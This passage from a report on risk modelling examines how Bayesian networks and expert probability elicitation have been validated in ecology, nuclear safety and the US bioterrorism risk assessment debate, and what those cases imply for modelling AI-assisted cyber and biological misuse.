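Ecologists have also tested networks on data. *Bayesian belief network models to analyse and predict ecological water quality* describes networks for a tropical river basin that combined field data, literature and expert knowledge. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back while building it, the two most reliable networks put 36 and 42 per cent of cases in the right quality class. The results varied little between rounds of testing, but most of the answers were wrong, although the researchers call the performance reliable as well as stable. The networks look better on weighted kappa, where both scored 0.44. This measure gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

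*Probabilistic ecological risk assessment for deep-sea mining* (Kaikkonen, Clark and colleagues, 2024) presents a case closer to AI misuse, because no commercial deep-sea mine had yet operated. Its network has 73 variables and 154 arrows, and predicts how mining phosphate nodules off New Zealand would affect 15 groups of seabed animals, immediately and after a year. Researchers had dragged a modified farm plough over part of the seabed and sampled the animals before, just after and a year after the ploughing. The modellers used these measurements to help fill in the network's tables, so they had no independent data left for a test.

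The modellers presented the network and its results to experts in a series of meetings, and the experts were satisfied. This is a test of face validity, and a weak one if the same experts had supplied the probabilities. The modellers saw no need for a numerical sensitivity analysis because experts had largely determined both the structure and the numbers. That seems to be a reason to do the analysis, since experts who fill in one table at a time can't easily foresee which of 73 variables will matter most to the result.

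The modellers also gave the release of toxic substances little weight for every group of animals because so little is known about it, though they acknowledge that it could be a significant cause of harm. In a misuse model, the same choice would make a poorly understood route to harm look unimportant. But Kaikkonen and colleagues publish the full tables and record how confident the experts were in each group of estimates, which was never more than moderate. Real mining could also prove their predictions wrong. For example, they predict that most groups of animals inside the mined area would immediately decline by 60 to 100 per cent in the more destructive scenario.

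*Bayesian Networks in Environmental Risk Assessment*, a review by Kaikkonen and others, analysed 72 studies and found that a high proportion had not validated their network. Among those that had, the most common method was comparison with another model, followed by sensitivity analysis and cross-validation. Most of the sensitivity analyses, though, were meant to identify the main causes of a risk, not to test the network. Only two studies reported that anyone was already using their network.

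In *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) checked 15 papers against a list of what modellers should report. Nearly 60 per cent of the papers described some validation and about 80 per cent some sensitivity analysis, but almost none described an evaluation by experts. This is surprising if expert evaluation is as common as Pitchforth and Mengersen believe. Perhaps modellers consult experts informally and don't report it. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the researchers had already used five of the papers to design their list.

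### Operators' errors in nuclear plants

In the nuclear industry, some networks estimate how often plant operators make dangerous errors. Published tests of these networks mostly compare one set of judgements with another, as Mkrtchyan and colleagues and Podofillini and colleagues did. Plants keep detailed records, but an incident shows only that an error occurred, not how probable it was. To estimate that probability, researchers would also have to know how often operators faced the same situation and made no error.

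Researchers can measure how often crews make errors in an emergency by putting many crews through the same one in a simulator. Comparisons of Bayesian networks with simulator data seem to be rare, perhaps partly because they take so many trials. Suppose a network gives an error a probability of 1 in 1,000. If 200 crews complete the exercise without making the error, its true probability could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, fifteen times the estimate. It would take about 3,000 runs without the error to show with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is no more than 1 in 1,000.

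Simulators are more useful for common errors. If a network predicts that a tenth of crews will fail under severe time pressure, 200 runs should produce about 20 failures, and 40 would show that the estimate is too low. Such a test could give researchers more confidence in how the network represents time pressure, but the network's estimates for calm conditions would still rest on judgement. Crews may also behave differently when they know that the emergency isn't real.

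### Conditions for a good test

Three conditions helped the cancer researchers: they had many similar cases, they could observe some of the steps between cause and outcome, and the disease worked in much the same way from year to year. The other fields meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Field | Repeated cases | Observable intermediate steps | Stable mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophageal cancer | Yes | Mostly, through medical tests | Yes, but the tests change |
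| Nuclear operators' errors | Few in plants, more in simulators | Yes | Mostly |
| Deep-sea mining | Only small experiments | Partly | Probably, but large mines may have different effects |
| AI-assisted cyber-attacks | Many for common crimes, few for sabotage | Partly | No |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | Almost none | Only in trials of single steps | No |

Common cybercrime comes closest to meeting the first condition. Suppose a network gives a type of attack a 6 per cent probability of success. About 18 out of 300 attempts should then succeed. If the true probability is 12 per cent, about 36 should, and random variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. A few hundred attempts with known outcomes would therefore be enough to detect a twofold error. But a complete count is hard to get, because incident records leave out most failed attempts.

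A more lasting problem is that the mechanisms being modelled change. The cancer records were more than 15 years old when the team published its results. Most of the information in them was still useful, but a change in the available tests contributed to the network's poor first result. AI-assisted cyber-attacks change much faster. A year of outcomes would include attacks made with several generations of AI, and defenders would also have changed their methods.

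Waiting for outcomes would reveal almost nothing about biological attacks. At Righetti's baseline rate of 0.15 per cent a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 98.5 per cent. At the rate of about 1 per cent a year in the main AI scenario, it is 90.4 per cent. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a probability of 48 per cent after ten years without such an epidemic. Government assessments of bioterrorism that leave out AI also have few outcomes to be checked against.

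### Partial checks on misuse models

Incident records can show that something a network treats as impossible has happened. In their Berkeley paper, Jackson and colleagues cite reports of people with no expertise in cryptography selling ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. If a network gave unskilled criminals no chance of doing this, these reports would prove it wrong. Some records also describe intermediate steps. Anthropic's account of the criminal who attacked 17 organisations covers which parts of the work the AI did and ransom demands of up to 500,000 dollars. But victims may not have paid what was demanded, and a company can report only the misuse it detects. Such records are therefore better for finding routes that a network omits, or events that it wrongly gives zero probability, than for checking averages.

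Records of biological misuse include plots and a few attacks, but hardly any test the whole pathway. These records can help an analyst check whether the model leaves out a type of attacker or greatly overestimates the number of attempts. Secret or abandoned plots make it harder to show that the model's estimate is too low.

Exercises partly solve the problem of missing failures, because the organisers can record every attempt and the step at which it stopped. A company can hire specialists to attack its own systems, or researchers can use a simulated network. Researchers still need many runs to estimate a success rate precisely. If Mythos Preview succeeded in exactly one of its ten attempts at the 32-step simulated attack, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. The result shows that the attack is possible under those conditions, but it hardly narrows the probability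 to enter in a Bayesian network. Hired specialists may also be more skilled than typical criminals, and simulated networks may be easier to attack than real ones. In biology, exercises can test how quickly health authorities would detect and contain an outbreak, which affects the number of deaths but not whether an attacker could cause an outbreak.

Trials of single steps, such as Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, are the closest equivalent to the checks on the cancer network's individual probabilities. But Touzet and colleagues list validated links between laboratory evaluations and real-world risk as a priority for future research, so modellers currently have to rely on judgement for those links.

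A trial also reduces the uncertainty in only one part of a model. In Righetti's chain, six factors multiply to give the expected harm. If all six were independent and equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale, measuring one perfectly would reduce the standard deviation of the result on that scale by only about 9 per cent, and measuring three by 29 per cent.

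## The precedent of bioterrorism risk assessment

The closest precedent for a probability model of biological misuse is the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a review of biological threats every two years, and DHS completed the first assessment in 2006. Its critics and defenders then argued for years about whether experts can usefully assign probabilities to an attacker's choices.

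### A ranking of 28 agents

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them against the United States, mainly to help officials decide where to spend money on biodefence. The analysts adapted a method from nuclear safety and drew a large event tree with at least 16 stages, from a group's decision to attack to the possibility of further attacks. Intelligence analysts and other experts supplied the probabilities, and separate models estimated deaths, illnesses and economic losses.

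For each branch of the tree, the experts gave a distribution over possible probabilities instead of a single number. DHS then expressed the risk from each agent as a share of the total, a step it called normalisation. Readers could see which agents accounted for more of the risk, but not how many deaths a year to expect from any of them.

### What the reviewers found

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In its final report in 2008, the review committee unanimously called for a better assessment and recommended that nobody base decisions on the existing one until DHS had corrected it.

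The committee reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, including one in the calculation of how many attacks a group would carry out. It wanted DHS to drop this part of the tree, because everyone would behave differently after a first attack and the other probabilities would no longer apply.

The committee also found the model too complicated. The part that modelled how diseases spread needed data that didn't exist for any of the agents. The committee recommended merging stages and asking experts for single probabilities, which it said would leave the analysis unchanged. The average risk would stay the same if the experts' uncertainties about different branches are independent, but single probabilities would not show how uncertain the result is.

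Other criticisms were about transparency. DHS had left key terms undefined, the software needed its creators' help to run, and normalisation made the results impossible to reproduce. The committee recommended a full mathematical description and a list of sources for every input.

The committee's most basic objection was that the event tree treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like earthquakes. It argued that the analysis should produce the probability of an attacker's choice rather than take it as an input. Suppose, for example, that a thief can steal a 500-dollar bicycle at a station with probability 0.2, or a 300-dollar one at a school with probability 0.5. The average gain is 100 dollars at the station and 150 at the school, so the thief goes to the school. If a guard then halves the chance of success at the school, the average gain there falls to 75 dollars and the thief moves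 to the station. The average loss per attempt falls from 150 dollars to 100, but an analyst who assumed that the thief would still choose the school would have predicted 75.

The committee offered three alternatives. The first was a decision tree, which resembles an event tree except that at some points the attacker picks the branch that best serves their aims. The second was a three-level model in which the defender invests first, the attacker responds to the visible defences, and the defender then uses the remaining resources to limit the damage. The third was a model from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others do.

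### The department's reply

DHS (2008) responded to a draft of the review before the final version came out. It admitted one mathematical error, in the equation for the number of attacks, but said the error did not affect the results because they were shares of a total. That is true only if the error multiplied every agent's risk by the same factor. This defence also supports the committee's complaint about normalisation, because by the department's own account the error could have changed the absolute risk by a factor of two without any reader being able to notice.

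DHS also said that the committee had reviewed the wrong disease model. It said the criticism drew on an email from an outside scientist who had heard part of a briefing about plans for 2008, and that the 2006 assessment used that type of model for only six of the 28 agents. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the full assessment is secret. DHS pointed out that the scientists who checked the committee's report couldn't have read the assessment either.

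In response to the suggestion that it use single probabilities, the department said it needed distributions to show officials how uncertain the ranking was. This is a good reason to keep them, because officials might otherwise have read the ranking as a reliable order from 1 to 28.

DHS said it corrected the equation for the 2008 assessment and added indirect economic losses and damage to farming and the environment. It kept the relative scale, in a new version that a committee member had helped develop, and postponed new models of the attacker until at least the 2009 financial year. After the final review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. The assessment continued and, according to the GAO, the US government's audit office, guided the department's laboratory research, which had updated the data on eight agents since 2010.

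### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, later developed the objection about attackers with the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. The argument of Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, runs as follows:

1. Attackers choose what to attack, and when, to suit their own aims.
2. Before choosing, they can learn things that the defenders don't know, for example by researching a plan.
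3. The probability of each attack therefore depends on what the attackers know and how they decide.
4. The defenders' experts can use only what the defenders know, so even well-calibrated experts may give probabilities that differ from those the attackers act on.
5. Defences based on the experts' probabilities may therefore protect the wrong things.

They illustrate this with two invented attacks. Attack A would succeed with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts the deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts them to 200,000. The attacker simply picks whichever attack is more likely to succeed. These are the expected deaths that follow from their figures:

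| | Attacker can't research the plans | Attacker can find out whether B would work |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare heavily for B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Prepare lightly for both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

An attacker who does no research always chooses B, so the defender should prepare for B. An attacker who does research learns in 40% of cases that B would fail and switches to A, so it is better for the defender to prepare for both.

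An expert who knew about the research could have allowed for it by giving B a probability of 0.6 instead of 1. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers might learn, but are concerned that analysts often don't know which research is possible. In that case, Brown and Cox recommend the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case, which here is preparing for both attacks. But a defender who considered the two columns equally likely would expect 120,000 deaths if they prepared for B and 132,000 if they prepared for both, so they would prepare for B. Preparing for both is better on average only if the chance that the attacker can do the research is above 62.5 per cent. The example shows that ignoring attackers' research is a mistake, but the recommendation to prepare for both also depends on wanting to guard against the worst case.

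Another of their examples shows how records of past attacks can mislead:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier for both groups. A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because elite attackers usually choose it, so a defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If the attackers then switch to B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles. This prediction assumes that B would be as easy for the other elite attackers as for the 11 who tried it, who may have had unusually good opportunities. A Bayesian network could represent the effect of skill by making it a parent of both the choice of attack and its success, provided that the analyst knew about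 the two groups.

Publishing an assessment can also change the attacks it is meant to predict. The ranking becomes wrong if attackers avoid the attacks that experts rank as most likely. If they copy the top choice instead, the ranking becomes accurate, but a random ranking would have been just as accurate had it been published.

### The case for eliciting the probabilities anyway

Barry Ezell and four colleagues, including Steve Bennett, who managed the DHS assessment, had defended its general approach in 2010. Brown and Cox quote them as calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" and as seeing "no fundamental difference" between probabilities for terrorism and those for natural hazards or machines, since all of these depend on current knowledge.

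Ezell and another of the five, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had given more detail in a 2008 note for DHS. They propose estimating the probabilities for current defences and attackers, then re-estimating them whenever the defences change. They concede that the probability of an attack is by far the hardest part to assess, but they expect experts to find it easier to say which of two attacks is more likely than to give an absolute probability for either. They see decision trees and game theory as useful additions to event trees.

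The note came with a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that event trees and similar methods are useful for terrorism, and the two with reservations wanted to supplement these with other methods. But DHS had commissioned the poll, and its organisers were defending the method. The experts also answered about event trees in general and may not have known the 2006 assessment.

DHS also argued that intelligence analysts already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. In a later reply, Brown and Cox warned that probabilities given this way could be worse than useless when attackers know things that the analysts don't. But DHS had a strong objection to the committee's alternatives, which assume that attackers pick the most damaging option. Terrorists can't reliably predict the damage, so an analyst would need to know what they *believe* would happen, and data on that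 are even scarcer.

The two sides disagreed less than their language suggested. The draft review had called the method "the wrong framework", but the final report advised DHS to explore models of intelligent attackers in addition to event trees, and the National Research Council said that event trees alone were insufficient. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to predict the effect of a new defence. Ezell and von Winterfeldt would ask the experts again, so the model itself doesn't predict how attackers will respond.

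### Which objections apply to AI misuse

Models of AI misuse also rely on experts to estimate how many people will attack and how often. This is a reasonable way to estimate the baseline for common cybercrime, because past figures come from many attackers and already reflect what those attackers knew and chose. It is harder to justify for state espionage and biological attacks, where a single group's decision could change the total.

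Failing to account for attackers switching targets or tools is most serious when someone uses a model to estimate a safeguard's benefit. In SaferAI's cyber study, each scenario fixes the type of target. If large companies improved their defences against ransomware, some criminals would probably turn to small ones, but the network for small companies wouldn't change because the nine networks are separate. The total benefit would therefore look too large. Similarly, attackers who are refused help by one company's AI model may use another company's.

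The number of attempts and the chance of success can also depend on each other through the attacker's choices. Brown and Cox point out that attackers who wait for a good opportunity make fewer attempts, but each attempt is more likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal would have tried ten targets, of which only one is vulnerable. If AI identifies that target in advance, the criminal makes one attempt and is certain to succeed. An expert who raises the success rate from 0.1 to 1 but leaves the number of attempts at ten will predict ten successes instead of one.

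Righetti's biological model includes one response by attackers, which is that they make more attempts when attacks become easier, but he chose the size of this effect himself. A decision model would have to derive it from the attackers' aims and beliefs. That may be feasible for criminals who want money, but it is much harder for would-be bioterrorists.

DHS's relative scale would be of limited help here. It can be used to rank scenarios, but a risk threshold requires an absolute figure.

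### The Lugar survey

A year before the DHS assessment, Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published experts' forecasts of attacks with unconventional weapons. Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 security experts and received 85 replies. These are their probabilities for the following ten years:

| Type of attack | Median | Average |
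|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack on a large part of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar put the combined risk of at least one such attack as high as 70 per cent, without explaining the calculation. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that almost two decades later none of these attacks had happened, and concludes that the experts predicted poorly.

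For the group as a whole, the evidence is weaker than that suggests. If the combined risk was 70 per cent, there was a 30 per cent chance of a decade without any attack. If the same odds applied to the next decade, the chance of two decades without an attack was 9 per cent, which suggests, but does not prove, that the forecasts were too high. For biological attacks alone, a decade without an attack favours a 2 per cent risk over a 20 per cent risk by a factor of only about 1.2. However, the four experts who considered a nuclear attack within ten years certain were wrong.

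The answers themselves are a better reason for doubt. Booker and colleagues estimate that the type of weapon and the length of the forecast explained only 8 per cent of the variation between answers. The rest presumably came partly from differences between the experts, but the survey didn't record their reasoning. About 12 per cent of the answers fell between 50 and 59 per cent, roughly three times as many as in the ranges just above and below, so some experts may have written 50 to mean "I don't know". The median for a chemical attack was 15 per cent over both five and ten years, implying almost no additional risk in the second five years. The survey also covered attacks with "numerous fatalities" without defining the number, so the experts may have had different events in mind.

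The selection of experts may also have raised the estimates. Lugar chose people whose opinions he valued, and he wanted to draw attention to the spread of weapons. Some critics argue that people who worry about security threats are more likely to become security experts, and that a high estimate makes their expertise more valuable.

Lugar warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but most readers ignored this. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it by mid-2023. Only 14 rejected its methods or results, while another 15 expressed doubts but used the figures anyway. Of the 94 documents that quoted specific values, just 14 mentioned how much the answers varied. Researchers who publish a median estimate for AI misuse should expect many readers to repeat it without the range.
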